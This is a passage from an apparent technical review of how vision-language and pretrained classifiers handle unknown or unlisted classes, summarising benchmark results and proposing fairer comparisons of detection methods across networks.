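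Giving a vision-language model the correct name for a class does not always enable it to recognise that class. In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 37 such models on 560 unusual concepts, including fictional objects and culturally specific ones. An image counted as recognised if its similarity to the correct name exceeded a threshold that only about 5% of ordinary reference images would pass for any name. This test is strict, since a model could rank the correct name first and still give the image a score below the threshold. Every model recognised less than 80% of the full set and less than 60% of a harder subset. Models from 2025 averaged 52.4% on the harder subset, only four points more than those from 2022.

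Vision-language models that answer questions can also fail to reject every option when none is correct. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested models on questions about birds and dogs, with "none of the above" as the only correct answer of four. When the options contained no class names, Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose "none of the above" for 3.2% of the bird questions and InternVL 2.5-8B for 17.7%, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. Both are small models from around the start of 2025, so these results do not show how well the best current models would do.

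Further training can strengthen a model's preference for the names on its list. *Vocabulary-Incomplete Unsupervised Vision-Language Model Adaptation* (Qin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that adapt to unlabelled images by using their own predictions as labels. If the list omits some classes, the model gives their images listed names and then trains on these mistakes. This favours listed classes much as recency bias favours recent ones. The paper's method groups all the images into twice as many clusters as there are listed names, so that omitted classes can have their own clusters. On a dataset of textures, it raised accuracy on omitted classes by ten points over the best earlier method.

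Strong pretrained classifiers also have trouble with difficult unknowns. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) applied 21 detectors to EVA02-L-448, a large network trained to classify ImageNet. The lowest FPR95 was 1.2% on photographs of plants, 16.9% on NINCO (a set checked to exclude ImageNet classes), and about 64% on the paper's own new benchmark. These figures come from the best detector for each set of unknowns, so a developer who has to choose one in advance would probably do worse.

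### Comparing small networks with pretrained ones

A small network trained from scratch learns its features only from the classes in the task sequence, while a pretrained transformer starts with features learned from many more classes. Ranking them together by AUROC therefore compares the networks as much as the detection methods. On CIFAR-100, for example, the learners in the OpenCIL benchmark averaged AUROCs of 69% to 75%, while Udayangani and colleagues got 86% to 91% from a plain linear classifier on a frozen transformer, but the two studies also used different unknowns.

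Bhatti and colleagues compared frozen networks using the energy score, with each model's threshold set to reject 95% of unknown inputs. CLIP kept 62.4% of known inputs, while ResNet-50 kept only 15.3%.

Pretraining can also change which method scores higher. In tests by Kim and colleagues, the replay method DER++ had an average accuracy of 46.9% without pretraining, compared with 32.4% for PASS. When both used the same pretrained network, PASS was 1.4 points ahead. A similar problem affects OFCL's accuracy comparison on MiniImageNet, where the learners' accuracy ranged from 61% to 99% on the first task, before any forgetting could occur.

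Even pretrained networks of the same type can't be treated as interchangeable. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) compared three vision-language models with B/16 transformers, using the same score:

| Known and unknown images | FPR95, CLIP | FPR95, SigLIP2 | FPR95, PE-Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, letters in many fonts | 10.3% | 80.1% | 60.8% |
| Pets, NINCO | 8.9% | 3.8% | 1.6% |

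CLIP was the best of the three on the first pair and the worst on the second. Raw scores can also be on different scales, so a threshold set for one model can't be relied on for another. Luo and colleagues therefore calibrated a separate threshold for each model.

A fair comparison of detection methods would give each one the same pretrained network, image size, class order, test unknowns, replay budget and information about tasks. Udayangani and colleagues came close to this by rebuilding Pro-KT and MORE with the same type of network and KAN classifiers. In this setup, Pro-KT's AUROC on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks was 83.6%, compared with 92.7% in its own paper.

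The comparison should also keep the test classes out of pretraining, as *Class Incremental Learning with Self-Supervised Pre-Training and Prototype Learning* (2023) did before giving every method the same network. It should test each classifier with several scores, since simply changing the score sometimes outperformed TA-KAN. Repeating the tests on a second pretrained network and on one trained from scratch would show whether the ranking depends on the network.
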